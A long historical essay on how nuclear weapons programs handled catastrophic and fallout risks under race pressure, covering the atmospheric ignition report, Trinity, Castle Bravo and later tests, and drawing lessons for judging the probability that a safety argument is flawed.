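The analysts had very little evidence. They could estimate Soviet bomber numbers from information about factories and air units, but for missiles they relied much more on indirect signs and on ideas about how Soviet planners thought. In a June 1961 annex, the CIA (1961) conceded that the trends were "at best only dimly seen". Gresham, in a popular history of the estimate, credits the new Corona spy satellites, along with other sources, with making such estimates credible. Soviet leaders had also encouraged the mistake.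 American analysts noted in another 1961 document published by the State Department that Soviet propaganda had used the country's successes in space to suggest a large ICBM force.

The Soviet Union was still arming. The September estimate strongly supported the earlier figures for Soviet medium-range missiles, and the analysts still considered Soviet ICBMs, bombers and submarines together a grave threat to American cities. But they had overestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union was building, and so had underestimated how much time the United States had.

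### Belfield's argument and Ord's replies

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, uses the German and Soviet cases to argue that governments should check whether a rival is racing before they start racing themselves. He and Christian Ruhl made this argument in a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, partly in response to talk of an AI race between the United States and China.

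Belfield and Ruhl argue that the American crash programs were supposed to stop an enemy from exploiting a lead, but the enemy had no lead. They conclude that the programs weren't needed for that purpose and mainly brought dangerous weapons into the world sooner. Soviet spies stole the Manhattan Project's results, which helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb quickly. ICBMs left presidents only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. Belfield and Ruhl say better intelligence could have delayed both weapons. They also criticize officials for sidelining the Army's and Navy's doubts about the missile gap and keeping the true figures secret for years.

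The argument is weaker for missiles than for the bomb. The Atlas missile had top priority in 1954, more than three years before Sputnik, so fear of a missile gap can't have started the American program. That fear may have made the program larger and faster, but someone would need to show by how much.

Ord's history of the bomb appeared a few months later. It contains two answers to Belfield, though it isn't a direct reply. The first is that racing Germany was reasonable given what people knew at the time. Peierls and his colleague Otto Frisch had argued in 1940 that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb, and that the best response was the threat of a similar one. On that view the Allied project was a kind of insurance, which can be worth buying even if the disaster never comes. Ord accepts, though, that signs of American work slightly accelerated the German program.

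Belfield and Ruhl largely agree, writing that American scientists were "surely right" to push for the project in 1942, given the intelligence they had. But Ord's defense applies only to starting the project in 1942, not to continuing it in December 1944. It also doesn't explain why governments so afraid of a German bomb did so little to find out about it.

Ord's second answer is that better information can speed up a race. More news of the German work before 1942 would probably have made the Americans hurry. If German leaders had known in 1942 how serious the American project was, they would very likely have expanded their own instead of cutting it back. The German and Soviet cases support this. According to *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995), the German physicists believed they were far ahead until they heard about Hiroshima. By contrast, the Soviet Union, whose spies told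 it about the Western work, expanded its program in 1942.

This is a good argument against letting a rival see your progress, but a weaker one against learning about the rival's, because the Allies could have learned more about Germany without revealing anything to it. Learning more still carries some risk, since the news might be alarming. By 1943, though, accurate news about Germany could only have been reassuring.

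### Risks taken for a race that wasn't happening

Saving time is worth less when the rival is less likely to be close to finishing. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival is about to finish, and accepts a 1-in-1,000 chance of a fatal accident to save a month. If the real chance of a close rival is 1 percent, the month is worth a fiftieth as much. By his own standard, he should then accept at most a 1-in-50,000 chance of a fatal accident to save it. This assumes the month has no other value, which wasn't true in 1945, when people were still dying every day in the war with Japan.

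When Compton's reactor in Chicago first ran, in December 1942, Germany had already decided against an industrial bomb project. People living nearby were unknowingly exposed to a small risk, partly because of the mistaken belief that Germany was still racing to build a bomb. Compton had no way to know that this belief was wrong, so it would be unfair to call his decision to run the reactor there reckless on those grounds.

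People who knew the rival was not racing and kept it from others are harder to excuse. By the end of 1944 Groves knew that Germany was not a nuclear threat. Staff who still believed Germany was building a bomb could not properly judge whether a dangerous shortcut was worth taking, or whether to keep working at all.

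## The atmospheric ignition calculation

A few months before Compton let the Chicago reactor run, Oppenheimer came to tell him that an atomic bomb might ignite the air and kill everyone on Earth. Compton could weigh the reactor's risk to one city against the danger of losing the war to Hitler, but no victory could have justified risking human extinction.

### From Berkeley to Trinity

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer was leading a small group of theoretical physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, in studying a possible hydrogen bomb fueled by deuterium, or heavy hydrogen. Edward Teller, later that weapon's chief promoter, noticed that an atomic or hydrogen bomb would create heat never before seen on Earth. Ord explains that this heat could, in theory, start a self-sustaining reaction in the surrounding air or water, which might then spread around the world. According to *Manhattan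 Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicists thought nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse with one another or with the hydrogen in water vapor.

Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, thought a chain reaction in the atmosphere was very unlikely. Oppenheimer still took a train to Michigan to discuss the question with Compton, his superior, at Compton's vacation home on Otsego Lake. In the 2023 film *Oppenheimer*, he consults Albert Einstein instead. Compton later recalled thinking it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

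Compton's reasoning is sound, although he wrote it after the war, when it was easier to take a principled position because the disaster hadn't happened. A fire in the atmosphere would have killed both sides, and Ord points out that a secret German program could have started one just as the American program could. If the physicists had found a real danger, they would have had a good reason to warn the enemy.

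German leaders heard about a similar worry. Speer, the armaments minister, wrote in his memoirs that he had asked Heisenberg whether a fission reaction could be controlled with absolute certainty or might continue as a chain reaction. Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" that the Earth under his rule might become a glowing star, though he also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Speer's question was about fission spreading through ordinary matter, whereas Teller's was about fusion in the air. The worry probably had little effect on German policy, because by Speer's account Hitler already doubted that nuclear research would yield much, and the army had already withdrawn from it.

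More calculations followed immediately in America. They convinced Teller and the others that a runaway explosion was impossible and had looked possible only because Teller's initial assumptions were very pessimistic. At Los Alamos, Teller gave the problem to the physicist Emil Konopinski. In a 1991 interview quoted by the Physics Forums user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Konopinski and a colleague found ignition "incredibly impossible".

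Wiescher and Langanke cite Compton's memoir, in which he wrote that he and Oppenheimer decided at the lake that physicists would need to do more experiments to confirm that a bomb would not ignite the air. The most important unknown was how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when they collide. Nobody had measured that by July 16, 1945, when the project exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert in a test code-named Trinity.

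By then the idea had become a joke. Fermi took bets on whether the test would wipe out all life on Earth, as Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts. James Conant, a chemist who helped direct the government's wartime science, heard someone joke about it a few minutes before the explosion. When the flash lasted longer than he expected, he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

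After the war, Teller took the risk at the first test more seriously than the jokes suggest. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, and that the risks had been greater at the first test because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive for making the earlier weapon look riskier.

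The following March, Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning expert on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that he was afraid an underwater test planned for that summer might ignite the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak" to an outsider. He worried most that the public might turn against science if it learned that the safety argument rested on flimsy evidence. The letter reached Groves, though it isn't clear whether it changed anything.

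Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote the fullest version of the safety argument in 1946, after Trinity, in a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually known as LA-602. References disagree about whether it appeared in April or August. It stayed secret until the 1970s, and Wiescher and Langanke give 1979 as the year of its release. Historians can't be sure that the physicists used exactly the same argument before Trinity, so the report is imperfect evidence of what they knew when they took the risk.

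### Whether burning air could keep itself hot

An ordinary fire spreads only if the burning material heats its surroundings faster than they lose heat. Konopinski and his colleagues applied the same test to fusion in air. They calculated how fast nuclear reactions would add energy to a region of very hot air and compared that with how fast the region would lose energy.

The energy would come mainly from nitrogen, which makes up most of the atmosphere. All nuclei carry a positive charge and repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at enormous speed, which requires an enormous temperature. Oxygen nuclei are more stable than nitrogen nuclei and would release comparatively little energy. In the reaction that worried the authors most, two nitrogen nuclei turn into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle, which is a helium nucleus:

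¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

One MeV is a million electronvolts. Chemical burning releases only a few electronvolts per atom, so each of these reactions would release millions of times as much. Physicists also measure very high temperatures in MeV, and 1 MeV corresponds to about 12 billion degrees Celsius.

The speed of the reaction depends on the cross section, the target area that one nucleus effectively presents to another. Nobody had measured it for nitrogen, so *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* deliberately exaggerates the danger wherever there was uncertainty. It uses the full geometric area of the nuclei, about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimeters), and assumes that every hit causes fusion and releases the whole 17.7 MeV. It also calculates a more realistic version in which slower nuclei seldom overcome their repulsion.

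"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" treats hydrogen separately because a bomb exploded near the sea could throw up great clouds of steam. The paper puts the expected cross section for a hydrogen nucleus hitting a nitrogen nucleus at only about 1 barn, and concludes that such reactions could not add much to what it had already assumed for nitrogen alone.

The energy would leave mainly through the electrons. A new alpha particle shares its energy in collisions with other nuclei, which gradually pass some of it on to the much lighter electrons. When a fast electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays. Air is very transparent to these X-rays, so they escape and their energy can't keep the reaction going. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the electrons' temperature by setting the rate at which they gain energy from the nuclei equal to the rate at which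 they radiate it away, and finds that they are much cooler than the nuclei.

The authors called the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy produced by fusion per second

If the factor is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures, where hardly any nuclei fuse, and shrinks as the air gets hotter. It reaches its minimum of 1.6 just above 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). Even at that temperature, the air would radiate away 1.6 times as much energy as fusion produced.

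"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calls this drop in the safety factor the "only disquieting feature" of its results. The drop is less alarming than it looks because the paper deliberately uses too high a fusion rate. If the true rate were half as large, the lowest safety factor would double from 1.6 to 3.2.

### How large a bomb it would take

A bomb would also have to heat enough air to such a temperature. In a small pocket of hot air, the alpha particles would escape before giving up their energy, and the pocket would cool. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" gives a calculated range of about 57 meters for an alpha particle from the nitrogen reaction, and uses this as the radius of the smallest sphere of air that could keep burning. The sphere would hold about 950 tonnes of air, or roughly 4 × 10³¹ nuclei.

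At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, so the nuclei would need about 6 × 10³² MeV between them. The electrons' share brings the total to about 7.5 × 10³² MeV. A kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV if every atom in it splits. The required mass is therefore:

7.5 × 10³² MeV ÷ 5 × 10²⁶ MeV per kilogram = 1.5 million kilograms

That would require splitting 1,500 tonnes of material and using all of its energy to heat the air. The paper estimates that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available for this, which raises the requirement to 150,000 tonnes. About one kilogram of plutonium split in the Trinity explosion, so the bomb was too small by a factor of about 100 million.

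Nitrogen nuclei can also rearrange themselves into carbon and oxygen. These heavier fragments stop sooner than alpha particles, so a sphere with a radius of only about 7 meters might hold the heat. But the reaction releases less energy, which makes the safety factor larger. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also considers the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built, and says it might be more dangerous than a fission bomb because less of its energy would escape as radiation.

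Finally, they argued that even a bomb big enough to start the burning would not destroy the world. In a large enough ball of hot air, escaping X-rays would hit electrons and usually take energy from them, a process related to the scattering for which Compton had won the Nobel Prize. The ball would then lose energy even faster. They expected this to put out the reaction after it had spread a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

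The volume estimate is more reassuring than the safety factor. If fusion had been twice as fast as the physicists assumed, the margin of 1.6 would have been eliminated, but ignition would also have required them to have underestimated the size of the bomb by a factor of millions. In his letter to Fermi, Teller wrote that energy is no more concentrated in a hydrogen bomb than in an atomic bomb, so a bigger explosion heats more air without making it much hotter. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet weapon of about 50 megatons in 1961, released less than a five-hundredth of the energy needed to heat the 57-meter sphere.

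### What the physicists left open

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" uses the word "impossible" in its summary, but its conclusion is more cautious. It says that it is unreasonable to expect the nitrogen reaction to spread, and still less reasonable to expect it to spread without limit. But it allows a "distant" chance that the atmosphere could burn in some more complicated way than the simple advancing front it analyzes. It also warns that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might cause a worldwide disaster through ground shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work highly desirable because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

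The project's secret official history stated the conclusion more confidently and credited it to "science and common sense". It also argued that matter in the observable universe seems generally stable. This argument is much vaguer than the calculation, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of how nitrogen behaves.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to fire nuclei of nitrogen, oxygen and similar elements at one another. Alexander Zucker, one of the young physicists who used it to take measurements, later said that for security reasons nobody told them directly why the numbers mattered. The physicists found that nitrogen nuclei fuse less readily than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the true safety factor was larger than the one in the report. Wiescher and Langanke add that a bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, and at that temperature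 the nuclei move far too slowly for fusion to be likely.

Wiescher and Langanke say that the fear of atmospheric ignition persisted throughout the American test program. The accelerator shows that somebody thought the question worth the expense, but it is weak evidence of serious fear, since researchers also used it to collect data for the hydrogen bomb. Work on that bomb was also reassuring, because weapon designers found deuterium very hard to ignite on purpose, even though its nuclei repel each other much less strongly than nitrogen nuclei do.

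Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, later re-examined the question. Its director, Roger Batzel, told the Department of Energy that neither the atmosphere nor the sea could sustain such a reaction, even with a bomb of unrealistically high yield. In 1979 the Livermore physicists Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood published a calculation that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium as they contain and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

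### "Three in one million"

Many people have heard a different version, in which the physicists calculated a small chance of destroying the world and went ahead anyway. It comes largely from "The bomb – the end of the world?", an article the novelist Pearl Buck published in The American Weekly in 1959 after talking to Compton. Buck reported that Compton would have stopped if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", Buck wrote, and so the project continued.

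In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the number in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists and warned that a nuclear explosion might still ignite the air or the oceans. Bethe replied in the same journal that there had never been any such probability. According to Inside Science, he wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

Bethe is the better witness on the physics. He worked on the problem in 1942, while Buck was retelling a conversation about events 17 years earlier. Buck's version also doesn't fit the physicists' calculation, which compared two rates of energy flow and gave a ratio, such as 1.6. Converting such a ratio into odds of slightly less than three in a million would also require an estimate of the chance that the physics is wrong, and the 1946 report contains no such estimate. Compton may have named a limit of three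 in a million in conversation, or Buck may have misunderstood him, but a calculation is very unlikely to have produced a figure just below that limit.

The threshold is interesting even if the story is wrong, because it means deciding in advance how much risk would be enough to stop. Some AI researchers have since borrowed the idea, calling it the "Compton constant". Three in a million was not a very strict limit. The world had about 2.3 billion people at the time, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting anyone who would have lived later. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) estimates that commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. Compton's supposed limit was about thirty times as high.

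### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Bethe's answer leaves a gap. If a calculation finds that a disaster is impossible, the disaster is impossible only if the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for taking this into account. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

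The total risk of a catastrophe is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk that the experts calculated, multiplied by the chance that their argument is sound. The second is the risk if their argument is seriously flawed, multiplied by the chance that it is. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but readers think there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

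The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them faced the scrutiny that papers in leading journals get. About 1 to 2 percent of drug doses in several hospital studies were wrong, although staff knew that mistakes could kill. Physicists may well be more careful with arithmetic, but Ord and colleagues doubt that physicists are many orders of magnitude more reliable.

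"Probing the Improbable" distinguishes three kinds of flaw in a risk estimate. The underlying theory may be inadequate, the model that applies it to the problem may omit something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. The theory behind the ignition report was fairly secure, since Gamow and Teller had used the same method for reactions in stars in 1938. The report's remark about more complicated modes of burning expressed doubt about the model. Exaggerating the fusion rate protected against an error in that rate, but not against a process the physicists had failed to imagine.

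For the bomb, the first part of the formula is zero if a sound argument would rule out ignition completely. If the chance of a serious flaw was 1 in 100, and the chance of ignition given a flaw was 1 in 1,000, the total risk was 1 in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit of three in a million. With the same chance of ignition given a flaw, the physicists would have needed to be more than 99.7 percent sure of their argument to stay below that limit.

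Both inputs are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on the second, the chance of ignition given a flaw. The physicists' most natural reply is that hardly any mistake would have mattered. Even if they had overestimated the size of bomb needed to ignite the atmosphere by a factor of a thousand, Trinity would still have been about 100,000 times too small. Someone who finds that convincing might put the chance of ignition given a flaw at one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, which would make the total probability negligible. The formula can't settle this disagreement, but it helps focus it on what kind of error would have been large enough to matter.

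A second argument can greatly reduce the risk if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a 1-in-100 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. In the example, the total risk drops to 1 in 10 million.

### A check by insiders

The physicists did much of what one would want. They raised the danger themselves, reported it to their superior and returned to it at Los Alamos, and the later report deliberately overestimated the risk. Teller, who raised the alarm, was also the most eager to build an even larger bomb. There is no sign that hurry cut the theoretical work short, since three years passed between the Berkeley meeting and the test.

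Ord objects to the secrecy and possible bias, and observes that the calculation got less outside review than an ordinary academic paper does. Ord would have wanted less than a 1 percent chance of a major error, and doubts that the project met that standard, because Los Alamos later badly miscalculated the yield of its 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test. That error is a fair warning about the people and their methods, but weaker evidence about the ignition result, which had a far larger margin than a yield prediction.

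The red team and the separate group of scientists that Ord proposes would have needed only a small share of the project's more than 100,000 workers. Besides challenging the physics, the red team could have argued that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too much to accept.

Neither group could have made up for the missing measurement. A second team would probably have used the same theory of how nuclei collide and had no better data on nitrogen, so it might have made the same mistakes. An experiment would have been a more independent check, but it would have been a large request in wartime, given that Oak Ridge later needed a special accelerator for it.

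If Compton's memory was right, he and Oppenheimer knew in 1942 that experiments were needed, but the project tested a bomb three years later without having done the most important one. That comes close to a safety shortcut, though the physicists could reasonably say that they had replaced the measurement with an assumption more pessimistic than any likely result. Blaming the race to build the bomb would require evidence that someone asked for the experiment before Trinity and was told there was no time, and the histories describe no such exchange.

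Only a few people made the decision that the remaining risk was acceptable. Daniel Ellsberg, the former RAND strategist, later wrote that he had found no evidence that the scientists ever raised the question with the country's civilian leaders. Ord argues that not even a whole nation had the right to decide for the rest of humanity whether the checking had been thorough enough.

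## Nuclear tests and criticality accidents under time pressure

The physicists had three years to work out whether a bomb could ignite the air. Fallout, the radioactive dust that drops from a nuclear cloud, turned out to be a real danger, but they had only a few weeks to prepare for it. CDC's *The Trinity Test*, part of a federal health study of Los Alamos, says planners saw fallout as a minor problem until scientists finished new calculations in June 1945, about three weeks before the test.

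### Trinity's date and its fallout

Groves wanted the test done by July 14, so that Secretary of War Henry Stimson would have the result at the Potsdam conference, where Truman was about to meet Churchill and Stalin. The test team wanted July 17. On July 7 Oppenheimer told Groves that the bomb's parts would not all be ready before the 16th, and they settled on that day. It was outside the dates that Jack Hubbard, the chief meteorologist, had first picked as best (July 18 to 21) and next best (July 12 to 14). Hubbard expected thunderstorms on the 16th but agreed that the test could go ahead. That morning Groves and Oppenheimer postponed it by an hour and a half because of rain.

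It's hard to say whether a later date would have been safer. The National Security Archive (2024) quotes a private letter the project's medical chief, Stafford Warren, wrote six days after the test. Warren called it a "narrow escape" and thought many people would have died if the wind had been steady, as an earlier plan called for. On the day, winds at different heights carried parts of the cloud in different directions. The weather the planners had hoped for might therefore have been worse for people on the ground.

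The hurry had a clearer effect on the safety plans. In June two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned of a "definite danger" that radioactive dust would fall on nearby towns and force people to leave. They suggested holding down the dust at the site with crushed rock, concrete slurry and oil. When James Nolan, a Los Alamos doctor, brought Groves a safety plan, Groves, who worried that an evacuation would attract reporters, asked Nolan whether he was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers, which were known for sensational stories. Groves eventually approved radiation monitoring and an evacuation force, partly because he feared lawsuits.

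The dose that would trigger an evacuation rose as the test approached. The safety standard of the time was 0.1 roentgen (a unit of radiation exposure) a day. Nolan's plan assumed that nobody should receive more than 5 roentgens in one exposure. Six days before the test, Oppenheimer and his medical advisers decided to evacuate people only if their total dose would reach 60 to 100 roentgens. The National Security Archive's account mentions no new medical finding to explain the change.

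Before the Trinity test, Army agents tried to map everyone living within 40 miles, as OSTI's *Trinity Safety* recounts. About 140 soldiers waited with trucks, tents and two days' food for 450 people, and officials had prepared a press release blaming gas shells in an exploded ammunition dump. Groves told the governor of New Mexico that an evacuation might be necessary, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but nobody told the residents. The National Park Service says some ranchers lived 13 miles from the site and tens of thousands of people lived within 50 miles.

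The agents missed the Ratliffs, a couple living with their grandson near a canyon where monitors found some of the highest readings. Louis Hempelmann, who ran the Los Alamos medical group, later estimated that the family had received 47 roentgens in two weeks, when the allowable amount was 1.4. That was below the evacuation threshold, so the soldiers might not have evacuated the Ratliffs even if they had known about them. The estimate also left out anything the family swallowed, although rain had probably washed fallout into their drinking water. Years later Hempelmann said a few people had probably been overexposed, but "we just assumed we got away with it". The National Cancer Institute has since estimated that the fallout could account for 9.7 percent of thyroid cancers among people who lived in New Mexico in 1945, and 0.3 percent of all their cancers.

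With more time, the agents would probably have found the Ratliffs, and engineers might have tried the dust treatments. It's less likely that anyone would have warned the residents. CDC reports that Groves had ruled out advance warnings when the danger still seemed modest, and he didn't change his mind when it looked larger. He wanted to keep the bomb secret, above all from Japan, and delaying the test would not have changed that.

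Groves sometimes put safety before speed. In a 1943 letter, published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, he asked Oppenheimer to stop flying because "the time saved is not worth the risk". At Trinity the two men watched from different places so that one could carry on if the other died. Groves took these precautions for people he needed, who did not include the ranchers. This fits the view that governments in a race protect what they need to win it.

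### Castle Bravo's two mistakes

In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that it could turn into a usable bomb. The United States responded with an emergency program to produce a deliverable hydrogen bomb. The program's most important test was Castle Bravo, on March 1, 1954, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory the United States ran under a United Nations trusteeship. Bravo's yield of about 15 megatons was the largest of any American test.

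The best-known explanation of what went wrong is that the bomb's designers misjudged how lithium would react. Nielsen (2026) explains in *Which Future?* that the bomb contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and that the designers believed only lithium-6 would add to the explosion. Lithium-7 reacted too, and the bomb produced 15 megatons instead of the expected 6 (some accounts say 5). This was an unrecognized hazard rather than a shortcut, since the designers don't seem to have skipped a known check.

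But fallout would probably have poisoned the islands even without the lithium mistake. In *Castle Bravo*, a government history, Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) argue that the expected yield would have contaminated the same atolls, because a smaller hydrogen bomb still makes an enormous cloud. A 7-megaton test that April sent its cloud up to 94,000 feet, while Bravo's reached about 115,000 feet. Every test of the Castle series at Bikini left measurable fallout on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 100 miles to the east. Kunkle and Ristvet also report that Los Alamos had calculated a maximum possible yield of 15 megatons for Bravo at the request of the scientists running the test, and radioed it to them on February 18.

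The forecasters' more harmful mistake was to expect that dust reaching the stratosphere, the calm layer of air above about 60,000 feet, would stay up until it was no longer dangerous. They therefore calculated fallout only from dust below that height, in a column 15 miles wide. Bravo's cloud spread to about 100 miles across, and coarse coral dust began falling out of it within minutes.

They had some reason for doubt. After Mike, the 10-megaton test of 1952, investigators could account for only about 5 percent of the radioactive debris. In July 1953, Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled Mike's cloud, reported possible fallout from the top of the cloud. The forecasters treated this as academic because they calculated that such dust would take more than 12 hours to land and would be weak and scattered by then.

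The task force did take some precautions. It assumed that dangerous fallout would last for 12 hours instead of the usual 6, and it allowed for smaller particles than earlier studies had suggested. It also rejected its weather officer's proposal to worry less about wind direction. But it added these margins to a model that left out most of the fallout, and a bigger margin doesn't fix that kind of flaw. *Probing the Improbable*, by Ord and colleagues, warns about such flaws.

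### The decision to fire Bravo

Before Mike, the task force had put the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, on a ship. For Castle, its planners resolved to make "every effort" to avoid evacuating islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet give two reasons for this: Mike had produced little fallout nearby, and the armed services had smaller budgets that year. This was a safety shortcut, because the planners knew the precaution and had used it sixteen months earlier, but it mainly saved money. Kunkle and Ristvet describe no request for an evacuation that was refused because competition with the Soviet Union left too little time.

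Critics have accused the commanders of firing even though they knew the wind was blowing toward Rongelap. At the midnight briefing before the test, forecasters described the low-altitude winds as light and variable. Their worst-case plot pointed toward Rongelap and neighboring Rongerik, where the Americans had a weather station, but they decided the dust would travel too slowly to reach either atoll. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, later told the press that the wind had failed to follow the forecast.

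Kunkle and Ristvet reject both stories. They say the important high-altitude winds were within about 10 degrees of the forecast and the fallout came from the top of the cloud, which the low winds didn't affect. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet for the Defense Department, so they may have wanted to defend their predecessors, but ocean measurements after a later Castle test support their account of the fallout's source. Still, the commanders had seen a forecast that pointed toward inhabited islands, and they relied on a model tried on only one explosion of that size. Moving the islanders first would have protected them even if the model was wrong.

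The schedule delayed the test rather than rushing it. The bomb was ready by February 27, and the winds that day and the next were somewhat better than on March 1, but the commander's orders forbade firing before March 1. Alvin Graves, the scientific director, complained afterward, saying that in future he would get a bomb ready as soon as possible and fire it when the weather was suitable. The cloud was so wide, though, that better winds might not have spared Rongelap.

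Urgency may have had more effect on how the task force tested the bomb. It exploded Bravo on a reef because the instruments needed long pipes on solid ground. This threw up far more coarse dust than an explosion on a barge in deep water would have. Dropping the bombs from aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, but the scientists would have lost most of their measurements. Los Alamos also disliked the idea of flying an experimental hydrogen bomb out of Honolulu. Designers in a slower program would have wanted the measurements too, so these choices are weak evidence that the race was to blame.

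Dangerous fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll within about five hours. The National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70* counts more than 230 people evacuated from Rongelap, Rongerik and Utirik, including 28 American servicemen. The task force evacuated the servicemen from Rongerik on March 2 but did not evacuate the people of Rongelap until March 3, about two days after the explosion. The forecasting mistake can't explain that delay, because a radiation meter on Rongerik had gone off scale on the afternoon of the test. An early official estimate put the dose on Rongelap at about 175 roentgens, nearly four times what the Ratliffs received, and the dose on Utirik at about 14. Many people on Rongelap had nausea, burns and hair loss, and they had also consumed contaminated food and water.

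The fallout also covered the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese fishing boat with a crew of 23, which was outside the area closed to shipping. According to Kunkle and Ristvet, that area existed to keep foreign powers from learning about the bombs, and the task force searched separately for ships where it expected fallout. *BRAVO Test*, a chapter in a history of the Castle series, says the forecast showed fallout spreading between northwest and northeast, and describes a search to the northwest, but the boat was to the east. The whole crew fell ill, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors attributed his death to radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from blood transfusions.

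Estimates of the total harm vary widely. Kunkle and Ristvet count about 665 overexposed islanders, while Nielsen writes that more than a thousand people were seriously exposed and that there were "many deaths", though the number is disputed. No islander died in the first weeks. Thyroid tumors and at least one fatal leukemia followed years later, but doctors usually can't tell whether radiation caused a particular cancer, so any large death toll must come from a statistical model.

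The task force held its next test at Bikini later that March but canceled two others, including one of a bomb that Bravo's success had made obsolete. That bomb was already assembled on site and might have been the most powerful the United States ever exploded, but Graves saw too little justification for setting it off.

### High-altitude tests and a halved bomb

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. When the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States hurriedly arranged a new series. In 1962, as part of that series, it used missiles to carry warheads high above Johnston Island, a small Pacific atoll, to find out how nuclear explosions at that height would affect missiles and radar. The two governments were also discussing a test ban, which gave both a reason to test while they still could.

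Three of the first four launches with live warheads failed. In June an engine failed in flight, and pieces of a destroyed missile contaminated with plutonium fell on the island. On July 25 another missile caught fire on its launch pad, and the safety officer blew it up along with the warhead. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium contaminated the pad, and crews needed nearly three months to clean up and rebuild. The next launch, in October, also failed. A slower program could have flown more missiles with dummy warheads first, so haste is a plausible cause, though the missile might have kept failing anyway. Skipping those flights did not save much time, because the cleanup and rebuilding took so long.

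The launch that worked, Starfish Prime on July 9, produced a 1.4-megaton explosion about 250 miles up. Earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the explosion, and they damaged several satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1, and the American communications satellite Telstar, which was launched the next day. Some of the radiation lasted for years. Small American tests in 1958 had already shown that electrons could be trapped, so the planners knew about the hazard, which extended to other countries' satellites, but they underestimated it.

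The Soviet Union was in at least as much of a hurry in 1961. Nikita Khrushchev wanted a giant bomb, later nicknamed the Tsar Bomba, to coincide with a Communist Party congress that October, and its designers had less than four months. They could have made it yield about 100 megatons, but they left out material that would have supplied about half of that energy and most of the fallout. On October 30, an aircraft dropped the 50-megaton version over the Arctic. At full power, the bomb would have spread much of its fallout over Soviet territory and probably killed the bomber's crew.

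A tight deadline doesn't have to mean less care, but this precaution did not require the Soviet designers to give up anything that mattered to the race. Their bomb was mainly a display of power, and at half strength it was still more than three times as powerful as Bravo. Bravo's designers, by contrast, would have lost the measurements they wanted most if they had used an airdrop.

### Two deaths at Los Alamos

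Two Los Alamos physicists died from accidents that happened after Japan had agreed to surrender, when no other country had the bomb. This suggests that urgency does not fully explain the carelessness there. Both were doing criticality experiments, which test how close a piece of plutonium is to sustaining a chain reaction. Surrounding the plutonium with material that reflects neutrons back into it brings it closer. If it goes past that point, it can give off a burst of radiation that delivers a fatal dose to anyone beside it in a fraction of a second.

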